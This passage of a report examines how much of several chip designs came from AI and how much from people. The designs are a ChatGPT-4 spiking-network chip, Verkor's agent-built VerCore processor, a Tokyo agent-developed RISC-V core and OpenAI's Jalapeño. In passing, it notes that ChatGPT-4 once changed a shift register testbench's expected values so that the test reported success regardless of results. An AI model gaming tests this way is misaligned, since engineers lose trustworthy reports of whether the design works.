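The team tried several approaches before it settled on building the network from the bottom up, one module at a time, and it drew the network's structure itself. Vitolo, Psaltakis and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language to Verilog*, report how many iterations each module took and what had to improve along the way:

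| Module | Iterations | Lines | Improvements required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 38 | 33 | Overflow and underflow, syntax and good practice, missing inputs |
| Recurrent neuron | 6 | 19 | Overflow and underflow |
| Layer of three neurons | 17 | 63 | Clearer requirements, syntax, overflow and underflow |
| Network of three layers | 8 | 37 | Clearer description of its behaviour, good practice |
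| Parameter memory | 12 | 21 | Clearer description of its behaviour, control inputs |
| Register | 5 | 6 | Adjustable size, control inputs, different reset |
| Memory control unit | 9 | 55 | Clearer description of its behaviour, syntax |
| Top module | 22 | 103 | Clearer description of its behaviour, connections |
| Total | 117 | 337 | |

Each iteration produced 2.9 lines of finished Verilog on average, but less than one line for the neuron. Vitolo and colleagues do not define an iteration, but it is presumably one message and the reply. The total number of iterations is close to the 125 messages for QTcore-A1, although the two teams may have counted differently. The table has no row for the testbenches, which ChatGPT-4 wrote in separate conversations, and it probably also excludes the abandoned early attempts.

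Vitolo and colleagues name the neuron and the layer as the most challenging modules, but the top module took more iterations than the layer. They attribute the high counts to overflow handling and code length. Length explains little here, since the 33-line neuron took more than four times as many iterations as the 55-line memory control unit. Overflow is the better explanation, and it had also caused trouble on the first chip. This time the team listed it among the requirements, along with negative weights and enough extra bits for sums. Three eight-bit weights can add up to between −384 and 381, which takes ten bits.

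The last column in effect records human corrections. It lists syntax errors for three of the eight modules, and a compiler could have reported most of those without anyone's help. For five modules, it lists a need for clearer requirements or a clearer description of the behaviour. In those cases ChatGPT-4 had probably written something reasonable that the team did not want, and only the team could say what it wanted. The missing inputs are similar, since leaving out an `enable` input that nobody had asked for is hardly a bug. Much of the effort behind the 117 iterations therefore went into finishing the specification, which was human work.

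The neuron also contained an error that the table doesn't name. To make the potential decay, ChatGPT-4's first version multiplied it by the leak and divided the result by 256:

```verilog
membrane_potential <= membrane_potential + input_current
                      - (membrane_potential * leak >> 8);
```

With a potential of 100 and a leak of 26, the product is 2,600, and the neuron should lose 10 after the `>> 8` shift. But Verilog keeps only the lowest eight bits of the product, which equal 40, and the shift then discards all eight. The result is 0 for any potential and leak, so the neuron never leaks. The team may have fixed this in the "bit width adjustments" that the table lists as part of the work on overflow.

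The final version avoids multiplication. It subtracts a fixed amount from a positive potential and adds the same amount to a negative one, so that both move towards zero. This works for large values but overshoots near zero. With a decay of 5 and no input, a potential that starts at 0 alternates between −5 and 0 indefinitely. This small swing would rarely matter, but it differs from the paper's equation, in which the neuron keeps a fixed fraction of its potential at each step.

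### A testbench with no right answers

ChatGPT-4 wrote a testbench for each module, always in a new conversation, which kept the test from inheriting misunderstandings from the conversation that had produced the circuit. The model may still have treated a bug as intended behaviour if it worked out from the Verilog what the circuit should do. Vitolo and colleagues fixed problems in the testbenches through further prompts and explained in more detail how they wanted the tests to run.

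They print the first and last versions of the neuron's testbench. Both change the inputs at set times and display the input, the potential and the spike output. Neither compares any of these with an expected value. The first version at least had comments such as "should not spike despite high current", which told a reader what to look for. The final version has no comments. It ends like this, with the messages shortened:

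```verilog
input_current = 5;
fork
  begin
    wait (spike_out == 1);
    $display("Spike occurred");
    $finish;
  end
  begin
    #10000;
    $display("No spike after 10000ns");
    $finish;
  end
join
```

The two halves run at the same time, and whichever finishes first ends the simulation. So the testbench reports either a spike or no spike, but not whether that result is correct.

The threshold in this test is 127 and the decay is 1, so an input of 5 raises the potential by 4 per tick. Starting from 0, the potential reaches the threshold after 32 ticks, and the neuron should spike one tick later. Working through the printed code from the start, with the earlier inputs, gives spikes at 110, 530 and 1,430 nanoseconds. If the neuron never spiked, the test would print its other message and still end normally. Even if the neuron spiked at half the threshold, the test would print the same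 message as for a correct neuron, only earlier.

So ChatGPT-4 wrote the test, but a person had to read the output and know what it should be to detect any fault. This is still better than the shift register's testbench, which reported success whatever the results, because an engineer who gets no pass/fail result has to look at the values. Vitolo and colleagues list more comprehensive testbenches as future work.

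### XOR, flowers and three digits

To show that the network could do something useful, the team tried it on three classification tasks:

| Task | How the team fitted it to three inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive OR (XOR): is exactly one of two inputs on? | Used two inputs and two outputs | Up to 95% |
| Iris: which of three species is a flower? | Dropped the last of four measurements | 96.6% |
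| MNIST: is a handwritten digit 0, 1 or 2? | Cut each image into three strips, one per input | 89% |
| MNIST: is a handwritten digit 0 or 1? | The same | 94.7% |

The team added two blank pixels to each 784-pixel MNIST image so that it would divide into three strips of 262, then fed the strips in parallel, which took 262 steps instead of 784. The paper does not explain its 95% accuracy on XOR, which is a little puzzling. XOR has only four possible pairs of inputs, so the inputs must have varied in some other way, such as in their timing.

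People chose the tasks and decided how to fit them to the network. In the first version of the paper, Vitolo and colleagues add that GPT-4 helped at this stage but don't say how.

These results are weaker evidence that ChatGPT-4's Verilog works than they appear. Vitolo and colleagues present them as tests of the generated design, but they describe modelling the network in snnTorch, a Python package for spiking networks, and do not report running the flowers or digits through the Verilog, so the accuracies seem to come from the software model. If that model used the equation in the paper, its neurons also decayed differently from the ones on the chip. A good score from the software model would show that nine neurons in this arrangement can learn the tasks, and most of the credit would go to the people who chose the arrangement and to the training software.

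Xilinx's FPGA tools fitted the Verilog onto a small Spartan-7 chip, estimated its power use at 65 milliwatts, and simulated it with realistic delays. The simulation loaded the parameters and then processed spikes. The layout for Tiny Tapeout also passed all its final checks, though these do not test how the neurons behave.

### Who could have written the prompts

The phrase "synthesized entirely from natural conversational language" is a fair description of the first chip if read narrowly. Tomlinson and colleagues report making every repair to the circuit through a prompt, even those an engineer could have typed in seconds, such as renaming a loop variable. The main uncertainty is the wrapper, because the team started from Tiny Tapeout's template and it is unclear from either paper who connected the design to the template's pins.

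The phrase also implies that an ordinary conversation was enough, but the paper's own evidence suggests otherwise. The team told ChatGPT-4 to flatten two-dimensional ports, to join separate neurons with a `generate` statement, and to use new loop variables. These are instructions about Verilog, written in English. The team also pasted the finished neuron's code into a new chat before asking for the network, so some messages were not entirely in English.

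Tomlinson and colleagues say much the same. They found the neuron's problems fairly easy for an experienced designer to fix, but expected "considerable difficulty" for anyone without that background. They conclude that the method is hard to use unless you already know the solution and can guide ChatGPT to it. They also warn that ChatGPT's confident mistakes on advanced topics can hide bugs and make verification harder. This is three engineers' judgement of their own work, and they did not ask a beginner to attempt the same chip. But the details support their view, since it is hard to see how a beginner would have traced Yosys's message about a numbered flip-flop to a loop variable.

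The laboratory has described ChatGPT's role in several ways. On GitHub, it says only that ChatGPT-4 generated the RTL. On Tiny Tapeout, the project pages *ChatGPT designed Spiking Neural Network* (Tomlinson, Lie and Andreou) and *ChatGPT designed Recurrent Spiking Neural Network* (Vitolo, Tomlinson and colleagues) name the model as the designer in their titles and list it as an author. It is not an author of either paper. The wording of the second paper became more cautious during 2024. In May, Vitolo and colleagues wrote that the first chip came "solely" from conversational language and called the second a design "described by ChatGPT". By October, they had dropped "solely" and called the second chip a design "assisted by ChatGPT". "Assisted by" fits the iteration table best, though it gives the model too little credit for the Verilog.

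### Tests on finished chips

Both designs have very probably existed as physical chips since 2024 or soon after, but neither team has reported testing one. In June 2024, Tiny Tapeout announced in *tt05 received* that the chips from the first design's manufacturing run had arrived and that the organisers' own test circuits worked. Four months later, Vitolo and colleagues still described the first design as verified through simulation.

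In May, they said they would evaluate the second chip's performance on silicon in future work, but the October version no longer mentions this plan. The chips from that run exist too, and Tiny Tapeout sells them. One went into orbit on a small satellite in November 2025, according to Tiny Tapeout's *TT06 Development Kit*.

Tiny Tapeout's *Silicon proven projects* lists designs that community members have tested on real chips. It includes dozens from these two runs, but neither of the Johns Hopkins networks. The list depends on people reporting their results, so this absence is only weak evidence that nobody has tried them. Each chip carries every design from its run, so anyone with one of the boards could load the weights and see whether the neurons spike.

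## VerCore and the Tokyo core: processors built by agents from few human messages

In most of the earlier cases, an engineer passed code and error reports between the model and the tools by hand. An AI agent does this itself, using a program around the language model that lets it run commands, read the results and decide what to try next, for hours if necessary. In December 2025 the Silicon Valley start-up Verkor gave its agent, Design Conductor, a 219-word brief for a RISC-V processor called VerCore. The agent produced a layout in about 12 hours. Verkor believes this was the first time an autonomous agent had taken a complete processor from a specification to a GDSII layout file.

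In October 2026, two researchers at the University of Tokyo described a more powerful design, which agents had developed under closer supervision. The researchers also counted some of what the people and the agents did.

### What the 219 words decided

The brief covers every stage of the project:

| Subject | What Verkor's engineers decided |
|---|---|
| Instruction set | RV32I, the basic 32-bit RISC-V set, plus multiplication; no compressed instructions |
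| Structure | A five-stage pipeline that starts one instruction at a time, in program order |
| Registers | Flip-flops, readable at any time and written at the next clock tick |
| Connections | A clock, a reset, and 32-bit interfaces to two caches outside the core |
| Signal timing | Inputs arrive 70% of the way through a clock cycle; outputs must be ready after 20% |
| Speed | At most 1.5 cycles per instruction, about 1.6 GHz, and the best possible CoreMark score |
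| Tools | OpenROAD's scripts for the layout and a process design kit called ASAP7 |
| Testing | A test that compares the core with Spike |

CoreMark is a benchmark that measures how many times per second a processor can repeat a fixed set of small tasks.

The brief could be this short because it refers to much longer documents. "RV32I" refers to a published manual that defines about 40 instructions, down to the meaning of each bit. In 2023, ChatGPT-4 helped Pearce invent the instruction set of QTcore-A1, so it contributed more to this part of the specification than Verkor's agent did.

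Even the two percentages restrict the design. At 1.6 GHz, a clock cycle lasts 625 picoseconds. An instruction arrives from the cache 70% of the way through the cycle, which leaves 187.5 picoseconds before the next tick. A request to the cache has to be ready within 125 picoseconds of a tick, or 20% of the cycle. The agent therefore had to keep most of the processor's logic away from the connections to the cache.

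The limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction proved essential. Verkor found that without it, the agent sometimes produced a processor that wasted far more time on branches and on passing results from one instruction to the next. A comparison with Spike could not have revealed this, because Spike works out what each instruction should do but does not model how long a pipeline takes to do it. Once a person had recognised that speed needed a test and put the limit in the brief, the agent wrote the test by adding a cycle counter to its testbench and dividing the count by the number of instructions in Spike's record.

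The agent made its own design decisions inside the pipeline. The five stages fetch an instruction, decode it, do the calculation, access memory and write the result, each working on a different instruction at the same time. The processor fetches the instruction after a branch before it knows whether the program will jump elsewhere. If it decides early, it loses one cycle on each jump instead of two, but it has to fit an extra comparison into a cycle that is already full.

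Suppose 15% of instructions jump and nothing else causes a delay. The processor then averages 1.15 cycles per instruction with the early decision and 1.30 with the late one. The early version would be faster unless the comparison slowed the clock by more than about 12%. The agent built both versions through to layout and chose the early decision. It also chose a fast type of multiplier that the brief had not mentioned.

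Verkor describes the branch design as a rediscovery of a feature of the original MIPS processor. MIPS is the usual textbook example of a five-stage pipeline, so the model's training data very probably included descriptions of it. Calling the design a rediscovery may give the agent too much credit for the idea, although the agent did real design work in building and measuring both versions.

### How the agent found a broken flush

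When a branch jumps, the processor has to flush its pipeline, which means discarding the instructions it fetched by mistake. An early version of the agent's core did not do this properly. The agent found the fault by comparing the core's register writes with Spike's and tracing the mismatch back to the flush.

A small invented program shows why this comparison works so well:

```
100: x1 = 5
104: if x1 equals 5, go to 112
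108: x2 = 7          the program must skip this line
112: x3 = 9
```

Spike executes one instruction at a time and never fetches line 108. A core with a broken flush fetches it while deciding about the branch, then fails to throw it away:

| Register write | Spike | Core with the broken flush |
|---|---|---|
| First | x1 = 5 | x1 = 5 |
| Second | x3 = 9 | x2 = 7 |
| Third | | x3 = 9 |

The two lists differ at the second write. The extra value comes from the line directly after a branch, which strongly suggests that the flush is at fault. A test that checked only the final value of x3 would have passed.

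The agent detected, diagnosed and repaired this bug. For QTcore-A1, people had detected all the bugs, partly because ChatGPT-4 could write only trivial test programs for it. The change is large, but the choice of processor explains some of it. Unlike QTcore-A1, which had no known reference model, VerCore had Spike, so the agent could not simply change the expected values as ChatGPT-4 had done with the shift register.

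### Human work outside the brief

The agent's brief included instructions to use OpenROAD for the layout and Spike for the testing, tools that people had developed over many years. This contradicts the claim in TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that the agent worked entirely on its own "rather than relying on separate automation tools for each stage".

People also built Design Conductor. A later paper, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), lists four building blocks of such systems: ways to manage the text a model can see at once, to divide work among several model sessions, to remember the state of a long project, and to supply specialised knowledge. The paper does not describe what knowledge Verkor supplied. If it included advice on building pipelines or fixing slow circuits, part of the design came from Verkor's engineers even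 though none of it appears in the 219 words.

Outsiders cannot separate this system's contribution from that of the language model inside it. The Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen looked for the model's name and could not find it. But a similar project suggests that a processor of this kind does not require a private system. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through the company's ordinary coding tool, on one workstation. The four runs took 2 hours and 34 minutes and used $9.80 worth of tokens, the pieces of text by which AI companies measure and charge for a model's work. The resulting five-stage core reached 1.55 GHz with the same design kit and passed all 40 tests in a standard RISC-V set. It is slightly simpler than VerCore, because RV32I alone has no multiplication, and a higher clock rate does not necessarily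 mean a better CoreMark score. Still, Hsu's result makes it likely that the language model deserves much of the credit for VerCore's Verilog.

Credit for some of the supporting files is less clear. Verkor's design notes mention one called `cache_model.v`, presumably a stand-in for the caches that the brief leaves outside the core, but the brief mentions no such file. The agent wrote its own testbenches, so it may well have written this too, though Verkor could also have supplied it as part of the set-up. Who wrote it matters for the testing, because a cache model that always responded immediately would never show how the core behaves when it has to wait.

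Finally, Verkor had to decide when the processor was good enough. The target in the brief was about 1.6 GHz, and the version that Verkor announced runs at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% less. It scores 3,261 on CoreMark. The agent had made several versions, and Verkor chose to present the fastest and accept that it missed the target.

### Weaknesses that Verkor reported

Verkor's engineers saw the agent make mistakes that an experienced designer would probably have avoided. Its first circuits for forwarding, which passes a result straight to the next instruction, often contained long chains of logic that slowed the whole processor. The agent noticed the problem only after reading the timing report. Once, when the design was too slow, it began deepening the pipeline, a major change, before looking for a simpler cause.

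The agent also sometimes reasoned about Verilog as though it were an ordinary program that runs line by line. It once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make a faster circuit, but the number of lines has little to do with speed. One line that multiplies two 32-bit numbers describes a far longer chain of gates than ten lines that each invert a bit. These errors used extra time and tokens, but Verkor says they did not prevent the agent from producing a working processor, because the timing reports eventually led it to correct them.

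VerCore needed "many tens of billions" of tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*, which also reports that the demand for computing grows faster than the complexity of the design. Verkor's engineers estimated that five to ten human experts would still have to guide the system to a production-ready chip. That is a small team compared with the hundreds of people who work on a leading commercial chip, but it involves far more human work than writing a brief and waiting 12 hours.

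VerCore has not been manufactured, and it could not be manufactured from this layout, because ASAP7 is an academic kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process and does not belong to a real factory. Verkor calls the layout "tape-out ready", but manufacturing the chip would require redoing the layout with a factory's own kit, which might change the chip's speed. QTcore-C1 got further in this respect.

In July 2026 Embedder and Verkor (2026) announced that an FPGA version of VerCore was fully operational and that another AI agent was testing software for it "on real silicon". A reader could easily take that phrase to mean that a factory had made VerCore, though it is defensible because an FPGA is made of silicon. In the same announcement, the companies attribute the 1.48 GHz figure to simulation. The FPGA version is good evidence that the Verilog describes a working processor, but not that the layout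 would work.

### Had the model seen the answer already?

Some people in the industry objected that the model behind Design Conductor may have learned from open RISC-V processors in its training data, which would have made VerCore easier to build. In a footnote to their May 2026 paper, Krishna and colleagues call this objection "specious" without explaining why.

The objection is reasonable for VerCore. Pearce had avoided RISC-V for this reason, but Verkor's brief was for one of the most familiar designs there is, a five-stage RISC-V processor of the kind universities use for teaching. Comparing VerCore's Verilog with that of public processors could detect copied code. It would be harder to tell whether the model had reused someone's pipeline arrangement in new code, as human engineers routinely do.

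Verkor's newer design, VerTQ, is better evidence that its agent can design a circuit without copying one. VerTQ uses TurboQuant, a Google method that compresses the numbers a language model stores about the text it has processed so far to less than a quarter of their size. The circuit also does part of the model's calculation on the compressed numbers. Krishna and colleagues gave the second version of Design Conductor the TurboQuant papers, an existing software implementation and a brief of about 380 words, and it produced VerTQ in roughly 80 hours. The team knew of no other hardware for TurboQuant, so the agent could hardly have copied a finished design.

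VerTQ's parts, such as floating-point adders, are familiar, but much of the work was deciding how to combine them. Its brief also left more of the design open than VerCore's did. The team told the agent to consider how to structure the circuit and which connections it should have, and offered only their "current thinking".

VerTQ cannot settle the question for VerCore, however, because Verkor had rebuilt the agent system, and the models it used came out in April 2026, four months after the work on VerCore. Krishna and colleagues describe the earlier system as "more like a highly skilled and inexhaustible implementer than a true designer". That description is more modest than most of the headlines, and it fairly summarizes how the work on VerCore was divided.

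Testing VerTQ was also harder, because the circuit rounds numbers differently from the software it had to match. With Spike, any difference is an error. Here the agent had to investigate each difference and judge whether it was a bug or an acceptable loss of precision. Most turned out to be acceptable. One was a real bug in a unit that calculates negative powers of *e*, where the agent's approximation was too inaccurate for some inputs. The agent replaced it with a longer one, equivalent to

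```
e^x ≈ 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 + x⁵/120
```

For x = −1, stopping after the third term gives 0.5, while all six terms give 0.3667. The true value is 0.3679. The agent decided which errors were small enough to keep, a judgment that people had always made on the earlier chips as part of accepting the work. Its evidence was limited because the simulation servers could run the complete language model only with a 64-token context, and real conversations are often thousands of tokens long.

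Krishna and colleagues describe three other designs from the new system, and the briefs they print show that the agent sometimes gets credit for a human decision. One design encrypts data using the AES standard. They find it interesting that the agent "chose significantly different designs" for an FPGA and for a 7-nanometre chip. The main difference is in the S-boxes, the circuits that replace each byte with another according to a fixed table. For the chip, the agent split each S-box into many short pipeline stages. But the team's brief for that version had already said that the old S-boxes would be too slow and that the agent would have to pipeline them deeply, which left the agent to work out the details.

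The amount of guidance varied widely. For a feature that adds up numbers inside a network switch, the team's instructions were more than twice as long as VerTQ's and covered the packet format, the counters and where to place a selector switch. The agent finished in less than a third of the time VerCore took. For a floating-point adder, the team first asked for 500 MHz and later raised the target to 800, and the agent reached 896. The team also changed VerTQ's speed target after the agent had built a first version, to see whether it could restructure the circuit. So "fully autonomously," as the paper uses the phrase, can include projects in which people add requirements partway through.

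The new system proposed complicated changes to the Verilog where a small change to the layout scripts would have been enough, and it sometimes aimed for unrealistic clock rates. Krishna and colleagues found that human review had become the main bottleneck. The only remedy they had found was for the designers to think through the limits on speed, power and area before the agent starts, which moves human effort from accepting the agent's work to specifying it.

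### The Tokyo core

Itoh and Kadomoto (2026), in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, describe a processor developed in several stages, with people involved in each. A person set the goals, proposed directions such as starting several instructions at once, approved work and decided when to stop. Agents wrote and changed the Verilog, planned the details, ran the tests and analysed the results. The project began with a simple processor that finishes each instruction in one long clock cycle. Itoh and Kadomoto do not say who wrote that first version.

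| Stage | CoreMark score per MHz | Clock (MHz) | CoreMark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction per cycle, no pipeline | 1.36 | 25 | 34 |
| Five-stage pipeline | 2.87 | 100 | 287 |
| Up to two instructions at once | 3.32 | 100 | 332 |
| Up to three at once, out of order | 5.44 | 100 | 544 |
| Final version | 5.61 | 130 | 731 |

"Out of order" means the processor can run later instructions while an earlier one waits for data. This is much harder to get right than VerCore's pipeline, because the results still have to look as if the instructions had run in order.

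The final version does 12% more work per clock cycle than the published figure for NaxRiscv, an open-source out-of-order processor, but it uses more than twice as much FPGA logic. NaxRiscv's published clock rate is also higher, though on a faster grade of FPGA. The training-data objection applies here too, because NaxRiscv's code is public and the agents could have learned from it, although they did not simply reproduce its performance.

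For part of the project, the agents worked in a hierarchy. One model, the orchestrator, wrote tasks and reviewed the results, while others, the workers, changed the Verilog and tested it. The orchestrator was a GPT model or Claude Opus 5.5, and the workers ran a smaller Qwen model. Itoh and Kadomoto counted the recorded activity behind three improvements to the processor:

| Activity | Count |
|---|---|
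| Messages from the human to the orchestrator | 11 |
| Tasks from the orchestrator to workers | 18 |
| Reviews by the orchestrator | 24 |
| Times the orchestrator had a worker continue or resume | 10 |
| Simulations | 115 |
| FPGA layouts, including resumed attempts | 40 |
| Runs on the physical FPGA board | 4 |
| Versions of the Verilog considered | 29 |

The orchestrator did much of what Pearce had done by hand for QTcore-A1. It sent the workers instructions on what to change and which tests to pass, and it read their answers. The 29 versions produced only three improvements, so most of the rejected work probably never reached a person.

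The 11 messages are only part of the human contribution to the processor. Itoh and Kadomoto warn that the counts are "not a complete census". The counts cover a fix to one predictor, a shortcut for copying registers, and a larger table for predicting branches. They leave out the biggest steps, such as adding a pipeline and running instructions out of order, and a person had proposed the direction for steps of that kind. The table of counts also omits the length of the messages, so any of the 11 could have been a single word of approval or a page of instructions.

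### A predictor that got stuck

The predictor fix began with an attempt to make the processor better at predicting branches. The new version needed fewer clock cycles than the old one in a short test of ten CoreMark repetitions, but 9.98% more over 8,000 repetitions on the FPGA board. The worker ran the board test twice and kept the old version. A full simulation confirmed the result more than three hours later.

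The orchestrator then asked a worker to measure each repetition separately. The new version was 2.62% better than the old one through repetition 237, but from repetition 238 until the measurement ended at repetition 2,000, it needed 10.29% more cycles. If it stayed that slow through repetition 8,000, it would need about 9.9% more cycles on average, which fits the result from the board.

The cause was in a different predictor, which decides when a load, an instruction that reads memory, has to wait. If a load runs before an earlier instruction has stored a new value at the same address, it reads the old value and the processor has to repeat it. To avoid this, the predictor remembers such a load and makes it wait next time. Its rule worked like this:

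1. A load runs too early, and the processor repeats it.
2. The predictor stores the number 7 for that load, which means "wait until the older stores have finished".
3. The load now always waits, so it never runs too early again.
4. The predictor learns only from repeated loads, so it never finds out whether the waiting is still necessary.

The load stayed pending until the run ended, taking up a place that other memory instructions needed. Comparing the processor with a reference model could not have caught this, because the processor still calculated every result correctly.

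At the orchestrator's request, the worker traced the predictor and switched off parts of the behaviour, and in this way found the stuck state. When it cleared the predictor's entry instead of storing a 7, the sudden slowdown disappeared from a run of 400 repetitions. It also ran the old processor with the new version's software to check that the software was not the cause. The orchestrator asked for a fix that could not get stuck, compared the worker's proposals and chose one that needed no extra memory in the circuit.

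| Job | Who did it for the predictor bug |
|---|---|
| Specifying | A person set the goals for the processor; the orchestrator set the requirements for the fix |
| Writing | Agents |
| Detecting | A worker, from two runs on the board |
| Diagnosing | A worker, using traces and experiments that the orchestrator requested |
| Repairing | A worker; the orchestrator chose between its proposals |
| Accepting | The orchestrator selected the fix; a person approved work on the processor |

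Itoh and Kadomoto contributed indirectly to the detection by building the project around long runs on a real board. With only the ten-repetition test, the agents would have seen an improvement and might have kept the slower version. A long evaluation took nearly four hours in simulation but 24.5 minutes on the FPGA, including the time to prepare the layout, so the agents could run one before choosing a version.

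Credit for the correctness tests is harder to assign. The agents compared each finished instruction with a Python model of the instruction set written for the project, but Itoh and Kadomoto do not say who wrote the model. If an agent wrote both the processor and the model, both could contain the same misunderstanding. CoreMark provides some independent checking because it calculates checksums of its own results, but it does not use every instruction in every situation.

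The researchers have published selected conversations from the predictor case and versions of the Verilog. These could show whether any of the 11 human messages suggested the cause of the slowdown. The researchers report no tapeout, so the Tokyo core, like VerCore, has run only on an FPGA.

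## Jalapeño and Redwood: what the companies report

Unlike VerCore and the Tokyo core, Jalapeño has been manufactured. It is OpenAI's first processor for inference, which means running a finished language model to answer users. OpenAI (2026) announced it in June with Broadcom, an American chip company, and credited its own models with accelerating "parts of the design and optimization process". Two months later, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) used a bolder heading, "We used AI to design the chip". The text under that heading is closer to the June version, and credits AI with exploring implementations, shortening the cycle of design and testing, and optimising the arithmetic circuits.

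OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed connectivity and other knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom also worked on making the design manufacturable. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* notes that OpenAI has never said AI invented the architecture, and concludes that people remained responsible for it. OpenAI's main evidence is a set of percentages, and it has released no message counts or chat logs for the project.

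### Comparing a block before and after a rewrite

In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that changes proposed by its models had reduced the area of standard cells by about 13% in Jalapeño's vector unit and 10% in its matrix unit. The vector unit applies one operation to many numbers at once, and the matrix unit does the large multiplications that language models depend on. The models tried different logic for the adders and multipliers, let operations share hardware, and divided the work differently between pipeline stages.

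A small invented circuit, which either adds or subtracts two 8-bit numbers, shows how sharing saves area:

```verilog
// before
assign y = sub ? a - b : a + b;

// after
assign y = a + (b ^ {8{sub}}) + sub;
```

The first version describes an adder, a subtractor and a switch that selects one of the results. The second uses one adder for both operations. When `sub` is 1, it inverts the bits of `b` and adds 1, which has the same effect as subtracting `b`. For 50 minus 20, inverting 20 gives 235, and 50 + 235 + 1 is 286, which wraps round to 30.

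To credit the saving to a model, an engineer synthesises both versions with the same cells and the same speed target, then compares their areas. Synthesis tools can often find a saving this simple by themselves, and then the two areas would be equal. The engineer also has to check that the behaviour is unchanged. A simulator could try all 131,072 inputs of this circuit, but a multiplier for two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion, so designers use an equivalence checker, a program that proves mathematically that two circuits always behave the same way. OpenAI reports that its model used tools from Synopsys, a leading maker of chip design software, to verify that each rewrite preserved the block's behaviour. OpenAI mentions this after describing later work for the chip company AMD and doesn't specify whether the early models did the same on Jalapeño.

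This is a good method because the old block shows what resources the circuit would have needed without the rewrite. But neither the method nor the finished Verilog can show which ideas came from the model and which came from an engineer's hints.

The comparison is also more complicated when a rewrite changes the timing. One of Jalapeño's multipliers became about 15% smaller and now delivers its result after one clock cycle instead of two. The surrounding circuits had to take the result a cycle earlier, and the check had to allow for that. An adder that shrank by about 15% and still takes two cycles is a simpler example.

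The size of a saving depends on how good the original block was. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared its models' work with a human baseline at Hot Chips, an annual conference for chip designers. The largest gain was 56%, for a multiplier of 16-bit numbers, though it is unclear from the coverage whether this was in power, speed or area. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the models had started from components that people had already optimised. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports that designers would have needed weeks to find the changes, and that Brockman thought experts could have reached them later. If the engineers had spent those weeks, they would have improved the baseline and the models' savings would have looked smaller.

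In August, Tom's Hardware reported savings of 10% for the matrix unit and 8% for the "SIMD unit", which is probably another name for the vector unit. By November the second figure had risen to 13%, and OpenAI gave no reason for the change.

OpenAI adds that the optimisations were "silicon proven" when it tested the first chips. This is good evidence that the rewritten blocks work, and nobody has reported the same for QTcore-A1. The test cannot confirm the percentages, because OpenAI did not manufacture a second Jalapeño with the old blocks.

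Even if the percentages are right, they are weak evidence of who designed the whole chip. The model might have rewritten every line of a unit to save 13%, or only a few. OpenAI also hasn't reported how much of the chip the two units occupy. If each contained a quarter of the standard cells, the savings would reduce the total by less than 6%. And a rewrite starts from a block whose purpose, number formats and connections somebody has already chosen. The larger decisions, such as giving each group of processing circuits its own nearby slice of memory, have no "before" version to compare with.

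The programming language makes authorship even harder to assign. ServeTheHome reports that the team used XLS, an open-source system in which designers describe a circuit at a higher level and a conventional compiler generates the Verilog. Neither an engineer nor a language model directly wrote the final Verilog for blocks made this way.

### Nine months from first RTL to tapeout

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said skilled engineers guided the models on the project. "We didn't replace our engineers; they just became super productive," Ho said in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*. Before tapeout, the team used industry-standard programs for the final checks on timing and electrical signals, because Ho saw no real alternative. People and conventional tools therefore did much of the work of accepting the design. Ho's account does not show who found the bugs or worked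 out their causes.

Ho says the project took nine months from the first RTL to tapeout, compared with an old norm of 18 months to two years. OpenAI's announcements count the nine months from "initial design", which readers could easily take to include the architecture. But Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that design work began in mid-2024, and Peddie, in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño*, dates the tapeout to November 2025, about 16 months later. If the old norm includes work on the architecture, 16 months is the fairer comparison, and the improvement is much smaller.

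Factors other than AI could also have saved time. Ho said the team had made "pragmatic trade-offs" and avoided difficult technologies such as chip stacking. Broadcom also reuses its own circuits across different customers' chips, which Tom's Hardware mentions as another way to shorten a project.

OpenAI and Ho give different dates for the start of the models' work. OpenAI says that it began using o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on the design in early 2025. Ho spoke of starting "that work, back in November 2025" and of how much the models had improved between then and tapeout. The design cannot have started that late. A nine-month design begun in November 2025 would have reached tapeout in August 2026, but OpenAI already had working chips in June. If tapeout was in November 2025, the design began around February 2025, which fits OpenAI's date. Ho may have named the month of the tapeout by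 mistake, or meant November 2024, when the team was working on the architecture. Early 2025 is the better date for the first use of models on the circuits.

The date affects which models deserve the credit. Ho praised recent models, including Astra, but OpenAI said in its August announcement that earlier generations helped to design the chip and the latest ones are helping to program it. With the latest models' help, the team produced new versions of some of the small programs that do a language model's heaviest calculations. These ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions written by human experts. This is another before-and-after comparison, but it supports crediting the models for software rather than for the chip's design.

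OpenAI has since revised the chip, and the new version does up to 25% more work per watt than the first. Tom's Hardware suggests that the original may have contained design oversights, and says it is "anyone's guess" whether AI or people were responsible. A record of the changes between the versions would make this easier to tell.

OpenAI let Shan and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, visit its laboratory and test Jalapeño's performance with their own benchmark. Outsiders can't check the savings in area, because OpenAI's accounts include no prompts, logs or Verilog from the chip. If OpenAI published the Verilog for one block before and after its rewrite, others could repeat the synthesis and the equivalence check. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in these claims. It is developing a chip design model with Synopsys, and the two companies will share the revenue,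 according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*.

### AMD's chips and two public processors

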